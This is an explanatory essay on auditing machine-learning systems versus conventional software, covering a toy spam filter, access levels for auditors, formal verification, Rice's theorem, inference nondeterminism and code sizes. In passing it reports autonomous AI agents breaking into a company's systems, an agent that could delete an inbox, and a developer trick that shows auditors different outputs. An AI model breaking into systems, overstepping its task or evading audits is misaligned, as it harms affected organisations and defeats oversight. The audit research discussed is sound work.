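# Auditing machine-learning systems and conventional software: short code, decomposition and behavioural testing

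## What is being audited: code, weights and data

Auditing a computer system means examining it to judge whether it does what it should and nothing it should not. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists the usual reasons for an audit: checking compliance with a regulation, deciding whether to grant a certificate, confirming a maker's claims, monitoring an organisation's internal practices, or looking for vulnerabilities.

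Auditing methods were first developed for conventional software, meaning programs whose behaviour follows from instructions in source code, whether a person or an AI wrote them. A learned system's behaviour comes mainly from numbers that a training process has fitted to data, rather than from written instructions. In a neural network, these numbers are called weights. Some engineers think learned systems are in certain respects easier to check, because the program that runs them is short, uses few kinds of operation and runs the same way every time. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put forward this view in a 2017 essay. Whether it is right depends on which part of the system is being audited, such as the code, the weights or the data, since a fault in one may not be detectable in the others.

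### One spam filter, built twice

Take an email filter that sorts messages into an inbox and a spam folder. A programmer could write it as four rules:

1. If the sender is in the recipient's address book, deliver the message.
2. Otherwise, if the message contains the word "prize", send it to spam.
3. Otherwise, if it contains more than three links, send it to spam.
4. Otherwise, deliver it.

Written in a programming language, those rules are the source code. A compiler translates them into machine instructions, called the compiled program. There should also be a specification, a statement of what the filter must do that is precise enough to check the filter against.

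Suppose the programmer mistakenly types "three or more links" in rule 3. A stranger's message with exactly three links then goes to spam, and an auditor who compares the source code with the specification can identify the line responsible. If the code matches the specification but a hotel's booking confirmation with five links still goes to spam, the mistake is in the specification, and the auditor can identify the sentence responsible. If the compiler mistranslated a correct rule, the evidence would be in the machine instructions.

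The second filter is a neural network, and it works on numbers. Let L be the number of links, P be 1 if the word "prize" appears and 0 if not, and A be 1 if the sender is in the address book and 0 if not. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes a network as a graph in which every node performs a small operation. One common kind of node multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results. Another applies a threshold, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which turns any negative number into zero and passes other numbers through unchanged. Engineers stack such nodes in layers, each taking its inputs from the layer before. A very small filter of this type might be:

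```
h1    = max(0, 0.8L + 1.9P - 2.4A - 0.5)
h2    = max(0, 0.6L - 1.1P + 1.3A - 1.0)
score = 1.2·h1 - 0.9·h2 - 1.0
```

A score above zero means spam. The eleven constants are the weights. Their values are made up for this example, and a working filter would have far more weights. A stranger's message with two links and the word "prize" gives h1 = 3.0, h2 = 0 and a score of 2.6, so the filter marks it as spam.

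Training sets the network's weights. It starts with arbitrary weights and a set of messages that people have labelled as spam or not spam. The training code runs a message through the network, compares the score with the label, works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have brought the score closer to the label, and moves the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over the whole set many times, until the errors stop shrinking.

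Suppose a friend now writes about the school raffle, with the word "prize" and four links. The network computes h1 = 2.2, h2 = 1.6 and a score of 0.2, so the message goes to spam. With three links the score would have been −0.22 and the message would have arrived. We could repair the decision by changing −2.4 to −2.6, or by changing 1.9 to 1.7, or by changing the last −1.0 to −1.3, but each repair would also shift the scores of other messages. The testing chapter of *SWEBOK v4*, a standard guide to software engineering practice, distinguishes a failure, the undesired effect that someone observes, from the fault that causes it. It warns that even in ordinary programs no theory settles in general which fault caused a given failure, since different modifications might remove it. This is a minor nuisance in the four rules, but it is normal in the network, where the fault behind an obvious failure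 has no particular location.

### Four things to examine

An auditor of the trained filter could ask for four things, each with only a rough counterpart in conventional software.

| In the trained filter | Nearest counterpart | Where the likeness stops |
|---|---|---|
| Training code, the program that adjusts the weights to fit data | The programmer at work | It contains no rule about spam |
| Inference code, the program that runs the trained network on a message | The machinery that executes a compiled program | With other weights, much the same code would do another job |
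| Weights | The compiled program | No human-readable source stands behind them |
| Training data | The specification | It consists of examples, and is silent about every case between them |

The raffle error would not normally show in the training code. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They and their students understand the code, but neither they nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how the trained network did its work. Training code still contains choices that an auditor can question, above all the objective, which is the quantity that training tries to improve. Cen and Alur report that around 2017 one objective behind Facebook's news feed gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes".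 The company's own data scientists later found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. A comparable line in the spam filter might penalise a missed piece of spam five times as heavily as a lost letter. An auditor could predict from that line that the filter would lean towards losing letters, but not which ones.

Inference code can have ordinary bugs. If the part that counts links also counts the addresses of embedded pictures, L is too high and good weights will give bad verdicts. A reader can find that bug in the code but can't learn the filter's policy from it. Cen and Alur discuss a closely related object, the model "skeleton", which is the architecture and the connections between components, without the weights. The toy filter's skeleton is the three formulas with eleven blanks. Cen and Alur think the skeleton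 gives perhaps the most interpretable view of an AI system. They cite the recommendation skeleton released by the social media platform X, from which outsiders learned that half of a user's content came from accounts the user followed. But models with identical skeletons can behave very differently.

The weights, run through those formulas, completely account for the raffle decision. An auditor can inspect every multiplication behind it and, with only eleven numbers, follow them by hand. With millions of numbers, the record would still be complete, but it would no longer explain the decision. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, did not readily compress below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people could not meaningfully understand even the compressed versions.

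Training data can suggest why the filter lost the raffle message. Perhaps the data included hardly any messages from friends that mentioned prizes, or someone labelled a few of them carelessly. The data alone can't confirm either explanation, because the same data can produce many different models depending on the architecture, the settings and the starting weights. Two training runs on the same messages might produce one filter that delivers the raffle message and another that loses it.

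For this reason Cen and Alur conclude that an audit needs at least black-box access to the trained model, which lets the auditor send it inputs and observe the outputs. They compare this to crash-testing a car, where access to the weights would also let the auditor inspect every component. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, accept that queries are useful but argue that they miss too much. There are too many possible inputs to cover, typical test sets miss rare failures, and an auditor with only black-box access cannot tell whether a good answer came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, to the weights and internal computations, and "outside-the-box" access, to code, data and documentation.

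The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since Cen and Alur also say that black-box access will often need supplementing. But their claim that the results of a black-box audit are sure to match how the system behaves in practice looks too confident, because a developer who controls the connection can return the model's answer to a different input. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated this trick on 1,500 small classifiers and found that access to internal layers was decisive for catching it. For estimating how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups of people, more queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access did. These laboratory results come from detectors trained on cases where the researchers already knew the truth, so they are better evidence of which resource matters for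 which task than of what a working auditor would achieve.

Working auditors often get much less access. Autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved.

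### A reading, a sample and a proof

An auditor can use whatever they obtain in three basic ways. The most direct is to read it, which works when the policy is written out in the text, as it is in the four rules.

A test means running the system on a chosen input and judging the result. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: the input, the program under test, the output, and the test oracle, which decides whether the output is right. In their example, a function that checks for leap years returns "false" for 1900, and a tester can approve that only by knowing that century years are not leap years unless they are divisible by 400. The oracle may be a person or a mechanism, and *SWEBOK v4* allows it to return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail. For the rule-based filter, the specification can serve as the oracle, because a tester can count the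 links in a message and compare the filter's output with the rule. For the trained filter, the oracle is usually a person who reads the message and decides whether it is spam, and two people may well disagree about a shop's newsletter.

Even with a perfect oracle, testing covers only a sample of possible cases. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, from an earlier edition of the guide, defines testing as checking a finite set of cases selected from a usually infinite domain. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously remarked that testing can show that bugs are present, but never that there are none. An auditor who tried the raffle message with one, two and three links would have recorded three passes.

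Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Albarghouthi writes such a property as a precondition, which specifies the inputs, and a postcondition, which specifies what must be true of the output. For the toy network, suppose the precondition is that the sender is in the address book, the word "prize" is absent and there are at most eleven links, and the postcondition is that the message is delivered. With A = 1 and P = 0, h1 is zero up to three links, and the score is then negative whatever the value of h2. From four links upwards, the three formulas reduce to score = 0.42L − 4.75, which is −0.13 at eleven links and lower for fewer. This proves the property for the whole set without running any tests. The property would fail if the precondition allowed twelve links. For the rule-based filter, a stronger property follows directly from rule 1,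 that every message from a sender in the address book is delivered.

In 1949, Alan Turing published a proof of a routine that computes factorials. Albarghouthi recounts that Turing broke the routine into single instructions, proved a small result about each and joined the results together. This is an early case of decomposition, which means dividing a system into parts that someone can examine separately. Turing could rely on a complete mathematical definition of the factorial, but the auditor of a learned system has no such definition to work from. Nobody has a formula for unwanted email or for a picture of a cat, and Albarghouthi considers a proof of full correctness unrealistic for such tasks. Partial properties can still be proved. One of his examples is that replacing "delightful" with "enjoyable" in a film review should not change a classifier's verdict from positive to negative. A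 spam filter could face the same requirement. Choosing such properties is a large part of the work, and Albarghouthi is among those who think it is harder than proving them.

### Three questions in place of one

"Is a learned system easier to audit?" is therefore too coarse to answer, and it helps to split it.

**Is the program text easier to audit?** This question compares the training and inference code of a machine-learning system with the source code of a conventional program that does the same job. The answer depends partly on how long the code is and how many different operations a reader has to know.

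The learned function is the mapping from message to verdict that the weights determine, and the error on the raffle message arose there. A network could have program text that is much easier to audit than conventional software's and still have a learned function that is hard to audit.

A filter is one component of a larger system. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2026) distinguish the trained model from the component around it, which prepares the model's inputs and passes on its outputs, and both from the complete system. Four members of their team sorted 80 groups of quality attributes by where they can be tested. They judged 10 to be testable only at system level, such as whether a product can share computing resources with other products without harming them. Their initial independent judgements agreed only moderately, so the count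 is rough. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of drawing a conclusion about the whole system from an examination of one component.

Both spam filters are open to that mistake. Suppose the address-book service stops responding and the mail program treats every sender as a stranger. Either filter would have delivered a friend's newsletter with six links the day before. Now rule 3 sends it to spam, and its score in the network rises from −2.23 to 1.82. The rules are as their author intended, and the weights have not changed.

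## The argument that learned systems are easier to check

People who think learned systems are easier to check usually start from how these systems run. A large conventional program contains many kinds of instruction, and the input determines which of them execute, so an auditor has many paths to consider. A neural network applies the same few operations in the same order to every input. On this view, an auditor who has checked those operations once has excluded most of what can go wrong in a run. The auditor can also read every number inside the network. Someone could in principle try every possible input, because a network of fixed size turns a bounded input into an output without any open-ended loop, whereas no method can determine what programs in general will do.

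### What a fixed sequence of operations guarantees

The claims about running come mainly from Karpathy's 2017 essay, *Software 2.0*. Karpathy compares a convolutional network, the type then standard for images, with a production C++ code base. He writes that a typical network is roughly a sandwich of two operations, matrix multiplication and thresholding at zero. Matrix multiplication is the multiplying and adding that the toy spam filter does, but for a whole layer at once, and thresholding at zero is the ReLU. Some of the benefits he lists, such as portability, have little to do with auditing, but four are relevant to it.

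| Property | What it guarantees | Fault it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Few primitive operations | Checking the code for a handful of operations covers nearly all the arithmetic in a run | A mistake in some rarely used instruction |
| Constant running time | Every pass through the network takes the same number of arithmetic steps | An unusual input that makes the program far slower |
| Constant memory use | Engineers know before the first run how much memory the network needs | A memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory and never releases it |
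| No unintended infinite loops | Every pass ends | A program that hangs |

For the toy filter we can state these guarantees exactly. It performs eighteen operations on any message: eight multiplications, eight additions or subtractions, and two thresholds. It does the same for the friend's raffle message, which it wrongly sends to spam. The count excludes the conventional code that finds L, P and A. That code has to scan the message, so it takes longer on longer messages, and a bug could make it hang.

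Karpathy expects "correctness/performance guarantees" to be easier because programmers have to write conventional code for only a few primitives. The correctness guarantee covers only the arithmetic. If the multiplication code is right, the computer will multiply A by the weight −2.4 as the formula requires, but −2.4 may still be the wrong weight.

Karpathy acknowledged the limitations himself. He wrote that training produces large networks that work well, but that it is very hard to tell how they work. In many fields, engineers would have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. Networks can fail in unintuitive and embarrassing ways. They can also fail silently, for instance by picking up biases from training data that is too large for anyone to examine properly. He also mentioned adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make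 a network go wrong. A network can have all of these problems and still meet the four guarantees in the table.

Another benefit on his list is a problem for auditors. Engineers can remove half the channels of a network (groups of nodes that work in parallel), retrain what remains, and get a program that runs twice as fast but works a bit worse. Removing half the code from a conventional program would probably stop it from running, but similar damage to a network may show up only as a slightly lower score.

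### Access to every number

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, argues that he has much better access to his subject than neuroscientists have to brains. Neuroscientists can record from a limited number of neurons while an animal responds to a limited number of stimuli. Olah can record every node of a network on millions of images, without noise, and return later to the same unchanged nodes. He also has a complete list of the connections and their strengths.

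Researchers can also intervene in a network by switching a node off, forcing it to a chosen value or editing single weights. Olah cites work by Bau and colleagues, who removed trees and windows from generated images by switching off nodes, and by Hilton and colleagues, who blinded a game-playing agent to one kind of enemy and left its other skills intact. Laboratories in different places can study identical copies of a network, so Olah and his collaborators all know one particular node of the image network InceptionV1 as a car detector. The number of nodes to study is sometimes manageable as well, because convolutional networks reuse the same weights at every position in a picture. Olah counts about 1,000 distinct nodes in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with some 150 million neurons in V1, an early visual area of the human brain.

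These are advantages over brains, but full access makes a network at best as easy to check as conventional software. A programmer with a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and displays its variables, can also read and change everything, and the variables usually have meaningful names.

Being able to inspect a network is also different from understanding it. Lillicrap and Kording assumed that they could inspect any number in a trained network, but they understood only its code, not the network itself. They lacked an intermediate language, between the raw weights and the behaviour, in which a person could say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They were familiar with experiments that visualise or remove parts of a network, but thought that none of these gave a good understanding of the large models of 2019. Two years later, Olah was more hopeful. He thought that people willing to look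 could read algorithms directly off the weights, though he called the work tricky.

Lillicrap and Kording add that for changing a system, the learning rule, architecture and objective are far more useful to know than the weights. That applies to someone building the next network, but an auditor has to judge one that is already trained, so knowing these three things is no substitute for examining the weights.

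### Rice's theorem and the finite network

The theoretical version of the argument rests on Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about semantic properties, which depend only on what a program computes and not on its text. Delivering every message from a sender in the address book is a semantic property, unlike having fewer than 100 lines. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

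Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the theorem to AI and sketch the reasoning behind it. Suppose a verifier could read the code of any program and report whether all the program's outputs were acceptable. A programmer could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, produces an unacceptable output if the verdict is "acceptable", and behaves well if the verdict is "unacceptable". The verifier is wrong about this program either way, so it can't work for every program.

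A feed-forward network, in which numbers pass through the layers once, is much more restricted than an arbitrary program. It performs a fixed number of simple operations and always finishes. If its input is n bits long, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and an auditor could in principle run them all and judge each output, so the question that was undecidable for arbitrary programs is decidable for these networks. With the number of links capped at 100, the toy filter has 404 possible inputs (101 values of L, two of P and two of A), and a computer could test them all almost instantly.

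But the contrast depends on comparing a particular network with programs in general. Auditors of conventional software also examine a particular program, and Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving things about it, as Turing did for his factorial routine. Once the four-rule filter has L, P and A, it has the same 404 inputs as the network and also has no loops. Programmers of safety-critical systems such as flight controls often work under coding rules that put a fixed limit on every loop and forbid the program to claim new memory while it runs. These rules limit the program's running time and memory, as a feed-forward network's structure does.

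Melo and colleagues attribute the benefit to guaranteed halting rather than to training. They propose passing each output through a judge function, a program that decides whether the output is acceptable, and substituting a harmless default whenever the judge rejects it. This works for any program that is guaranteed to halt, including a conventional one. They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge. A perfect judge for spam, for example, would itself be a specification of spam, which nobody has.

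A further objection is that every real computer is finite. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so in theory all questions about its behaviour are decidable. Melo and colleagues reply that only checks that are practical to run should count, and contrast a search through 2⁸⁰ possibilities with one through 2^1,000,000, the number of states of a megabit of memory. That standard is sensible, but most networks fail it too. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 dots has 784 bits, which gives about 10²³⁶ possible pictures, far more than 2⁸⁰. There are cleverer methods than trying every input, but proofs about large networks still take a lot of computation.

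Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, complicate the argument further because they accept texts of any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders, which are transformers that read a text and return a single value, as a spam classifier would. They proved that, for a commonly studied class of encoders with idealised arithmetic, no algorithm can decide whether any text exists that a given encoder accepts. The question becomes decidable if the length of the text is limited, or if the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. However, they also proved that the worst case still requires so much computation that they consider fully automatic reasoning with correct and complete answers practically intractable. Methods that sometimes return no answer remain possible.

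Researchers also disagree about how far these results extend. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that a single finite system is decidable but objects that Melo and colleagues' solution does not extend to all finite systems at once. He also argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that rewrites itself will keep a certified property. The first objection matters little to an auditor with one frozen set of weights, who has little need of a method for all finite systems. The second matters more, because a certificate for the current weights does not cover their replacements. By contrast, Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that Rice's theorem does not in general rule out deciding whether an arbitrary machine has traits such as being contained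 or moral. Neither position gives much reason to prefer a network to a conventional program with the same limits on its loops and inputs.

### Generated text, routing and agents

Karpathy had in mind networks that make a single pass over a picture. A language model runs repeatedly, each time adding one token (a word or a piece of a word) to the text so far, until it produces a special end marker. As Melo and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees in advance that the marker will come, so developers limit the number of steps. This protection against infinite loops is a line of conventional code, like the limit a careful programmer would put on any other loop.

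The other guarantees weaken in a similar way. In a transformer, the computation for each token draws on other tokens, and the work in each layer grows with the square of the text's length. Inference programs also store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, so memory use grows with the text. Time and memory are no longer constant, but engineers who fix a maximum length can still calculate a maximum for both. Some developers deliberately make runs longer. Melo and colleagues describe a technique for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The technique suppresses the end-of-reasoning marker and inserts the word "Wait" so that the model continues.

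Many recent models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small routing component picks a few of many sub-networks to process each token. The amount of arithmetic per token can stay roughly constant, but different inputs pass through different weights. This brings back something like the branches of a conventional program, except that training sets the conditions for taking each branch and nobody has written them down.

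An agent is a model that acts in repeated steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. Each pass through the model ends, but the loop around it may run forever. A tool may also be an arbitrary program, and if the agent can write and run code, Rice's theorem applies fully to that code. A counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps restores the guarantee of halting. Melo and colleagues state that this guarantee makes it decidable whether the agent behaves acceptably, but does not show that it does. For example, a mail agent limited to twenty steps will stop, but it could still delete the inbox before then.

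### Identical requests, different outputs

Language models often give different text for the same request, even when set to avoid random choices. This contradicts what seems the safest part of the argument, the claim that a network always runs the same way. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how the inference program chooses among them. Above zero, the program picks at random, favouring the more probable tokens. At zero it always takes the most probable one, so the same request should always give the same text.

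Part of the explanation is rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a network as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the sum. If they kept three digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101.

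Rounding alone does not explain why the order varies between identical requests. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He had a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, repeat one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit. A GPU can evidently return the same numbers when it receives the same work, although a common explanation for the variation was that its many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

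The arithmetic that a server does for one user can depend on how many other people are using it. The server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split long sums into pieces in whatever way is fastest for the current batch size. This changes the order in which numbers are added, which can slightly change how the result is rounded. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these small differences spread through the layers and from one step to the next, and can eventually change the output. This happens when two candidate tokens have almost equal probabilities and a difference in the last digits reverses their ranking. The model then generates the rest of its output from a different text.

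To see how much this matters, He asked the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. This produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

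He then replaced the kernels for the three operations that involve long sums, which are matrix multiplication, attention (the step that relates tokens to one another) and a normalisation step. The new kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. In attention, for example, the new kernel always splits a sum over 1,000 elements into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, whereas the usual method chooses a number of equal blocks to suit the load on the hardware. With these kernels all 1,000 answers were identical, but the computation was slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

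The experiment is convincing evidence of the cause, since eliminating it removed all the variation. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem occurs, because He used one prompt and one model, and the two birthplaces given for Feynman are both correct. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured how accuracy is affected. They ran models under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always taking the most probable token. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, they found almost no variation. The 16-bit figures are extremes, but differences that large could change whether a model is judged to have passed a test.

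This is a nuisance for auditors, because a failure recorded on a busy afternoon may not reappear when the auditor repeats the request at night. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that regression suites, sets of old tests that engineers rerun after a change, rely on the same request giving the same output. Conventional programs that do several things at once can be just as hard to reproduce, and ordinary engineering can address the problem in language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on He's work. He's method does not promise the same output on a different type of GPU or a different software version, so an auditor who wants repeatable results has to keep those the same too.

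### Comparing programs that do the same job

Halting, bounded time, bounded memory and repeatability are guarantees about how a system runs, and a system can meet all of them and still give wrong outputs. A deterministic filter that loses the raffle message, for example, will lose it every time. Trying every input is the only step in the argument that would establish correct behaviour, and it requires an input small enough to test exhaustively and someone who can judge each output. When both are available, it works equally well on a conventional program.

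Karpathy's comparison is also weak because a network for images and a production C++ code base normally do different jobs. Some of the simplicity he saw in the network may come from its having only one job. A fair comparison uses the same task for both, and its result depends on which task is chosen.

Lillicrap and Kording give examples from both ends of the range. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. An auditor would rather have those three rules than a network trained to play as well. For the board game Go, nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a position. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, but they have largely failed because however many rules they write down, the missing ones still matter a great deal.

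Recognising objects is closer to Go. Lillicrap and Kording think that most of the information in an object-recognition network comes from the world, which is full of details that don't follow from any general rule. Balloons, for instance, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A hand-written program that recognised objects equally well would presumably need the same details in some form, so it would be enormous too. An auditor could read any line of it but might still not understand the whole program.

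For many tasks no such program exists. Karpathy observed that for a large share of real problems it is much easier to collect examples of the desired behaviour than to write the program, and that engineers had been replacing hand-written methods with better-performing networks in image recognition, speech recognition and translation. The practical alternative to the network is a weaker program that people can understand. With Karpathy's accuracy figures of 90% and 99%, the weaker program would get 100 pictures in every 1,000 wrong and the network 10. But an auditor of the weaker program may be able to say beforehand which kinds of picture will cause errors, and an auditor of the network usually can't. Someone sorting holiday photographs would choose the network because it makes fewer errors, but a hospital might prefer the weaker program if it could pass the pictures likely to cause errors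 to a doctor.

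## Auditing the code: short training programs and large conventional ones

The code that trains a language model can be short enough to read in one sitting. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains a small language model and generates text with it. The program reads 32,033 first names, gives each letter a number, trains a transformer with 4,192 weights for 1,000 steps, and prints twenty invented names such as "vialan" and "karai". Karpathy describes the file as the complete algorithm for training and running a GPT, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and says that anything beyond it only improves efficiency.

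A 200-line program can contain the whole method for training a machine-learning model, which helps an auditor who wants to know how such models learn. No large conventional program has a version that short containing its whole method. But in a commercial machine-learning system, the rest of the code runs to millions of lines, and a bug in any of them can change what the model learns or what its users see.

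### Counting the lines

Karpathy has published two larger programs of the same kind. *nanoGPT* has about 300 lines for the training loop and another 300 for the model. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in about four days on eight GPUs. *nanochat* (2025) covers every step needed to make a simple chatbot, from preparing the text to running a web page where people can talk to the model. An early version had 8,304 lines in 44 files and could train a chatbot for about $100, though Karpathy said that talking to it was like talking to a kindergartener.

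The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is the usual example of a large conventional program. In June 2026, sk ran four counting tools on a test release of the kernel for *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*. Its files had 43,179,595 lines in total, and two of the tools agreed that about 32.4 million were code rather than comments or blank lines. Leemhuis noted in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that the kernel had more than doubled in size since mid-2015 and was gaining about 400,000 lines with each version.

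These totals exaggerate what an auditor of one computer would have to read. Most of the kernel's growth comes from drivers, the programs that operate particular pieces of hardware, and a computer loads only the drivers it needs. The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines, many of them in automatically generated lists of hardware settings. The totals also depend on the tool used to count them. One of sk's four tools did not recognise a type of file that describes hardware, so it missed about two million lines, ten thousand times the length of microgpt.

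### What the short programs call

Programs call other programs to do part of their work, and an auditor who reads only the top layer is trusting all the others. microgpt calls few other programs. Karpathy's source file imports three standard Python modules, for files, mathematics and random numbers, and a fourth to download the names if they are missing. It needs the Python interpreter, which is a large conventional program, but no machine-learning software. Without that software, microgpt handles one number at a time, which makes it slow.

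The larger programs get their speed from a framework, a library that operates on whole tables of numbers and computes the gradients needed for training. nanoGPT and nanochat both use PyTorch. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) describes how a single line of PyTorch code passes through several layers of software, which convert the data to the right types, determine which device should do the work, and pass the job to a kernel that does the arithmetic. Most of these kernels are written in C++ or in CUDA, a language for Nvidia's GPUs, and depend on a compiler. On an AMD chip, the work then goes through the 6.35-million-line driver in the Linux kernel.

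PyTorch itself is much longer than the programs that use it. An automatically generated guide by Factory counts about 570,000 lines of Python, 800,000 of C++, 390,000 of C++ headers and 110,000 of CUDA, or about 1.87 million in total, excluding code from other projects. Nobody seems to have checked these figures by hand. Open Hub, which measures open-source projects, counts 4,382,170 lines of code in TensorFlow, an older framework from Google.

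Suppose a careful auditor reads 200 lines of code an hour and works 1,800 hours a year.

| Program | Approximate lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 | 1 hour |
| nanoGPT | 600 | 3 hours |
| nanochat | 8,304 | 42 hours |
| PyTorch | 1.87 million | 5 years |
| TensorFlow | 4.4 million | 12 years |
| Linux kernel 7.2, code only | 32.4 million | 90 years |

Nanochat would take a week to read, and the framework underneath it would take years. These estimates rest on an assumed reading speed, and some of the counts include comments, but the gaps are too large for either to matter.

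A deployed model also needs serving software, which receives users' requests and runs the model on them. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) describes vLLM, the most widely used open-source program for this. vLLM supports more than 1,000 model architectures and more than 600 types of chip, and Luu says it is so hard to keep stable because of this variety. In June 2026 its developers merged 1,918 changes, or about 64 a day. At that rate, code that an auditor had approved would change more than 400 times within a week.

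The software that prepares the training data also needs auditing. microgpt reads its names from one file, but Karpathy explains that production models train on trillions of tokens, which developers have to filter for quality, deduplicate and mix in chosen proportions. Conventional programs carry out each of these steps. If the filter is wrong, the model will train on the wrong text even if the training code is correct.

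Conventional programs also depend on compilers, libraries and operating systems, so a fair comparison counts Linux for both a learned system and a payroll program that runs on the same server. The learned system adds the framework, the compute kernels, the serving software and the data pipeline, which are enough to cancel most of the advantage of a short training program.

Engineers at Google made a similar point more than ten years ago. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew a deployed learning system as a tiny box of learning code surrounded by larger boxes for jobs such as collecting and checking data, managing machines and serving predictions. They estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which connects general-purpose packages to everything else. They based the estimate on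 experience rather than a count, and the systems they knew predated language models.

Karpathy's programs allow a rough check. If microgpt's 200 lines are the algorithm, they would make up 2.4% of nanochat's code, not counting PyTorch. In *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, Alenezi (2026) reviews the research since 2015 and finds that the direction of the change is well established but its size is poorly measured. Alenezi argues that engineers can reproduce how a learned system behaved on a past date only if they have the exact version of the code, the data, the rules for transforming the data, the weights, any prompts and the computing environment.

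### Reading, scanning, fuzzing and proving

Engineers audit conventional code in four main ways. The oldest is code review, in which a second programmer reads a change before it goes into the program. Reviewers can notice almost any kind of mistake, including a misunderstanding of what the program is for, but they read slowly and get tired.

Static analysis tools examine source code without running it and look for known patterns of error, such as using a variable before it has a value or writing past the end of a block of memory. They can scan millions of lines, but they raise false alarms and can't determine whether a correctly written rule is the intended one. For example, a static analyser would not flag a spam filter that checks for "three or more links" when the specification requires "more than three".

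Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and watching for crashes. To fuzz the link counter in the spam filter, an engineer would feed it messages with broken addresses, missing brackets or a million links. Fuzzing is convenient because a crash is wrong whatever the input was, so nobody has to work out the right answer for each input. But watching only for crashes misses any error that produces a plausible answer.

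Even a small piece of software takes time to audit properly. In March 2023 the security company Trail of Bits reviewed SafeTensors, a format for storing model weights, for the research group EleutherAI. The review took two weeks of effort (Trail of Bits, *SafeTensors*, 2023). It covered how a file of weights is stored and read, so it could not show whether any particular weights were good.

Proof takes the most work of any method, and the best-known example is the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Like Linux, seL4 controls which programs can use the processor and memory, but unlike Linux, it leaves drivers and most other services to programs outside the kernel. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code meets its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a language close to machine instructions.

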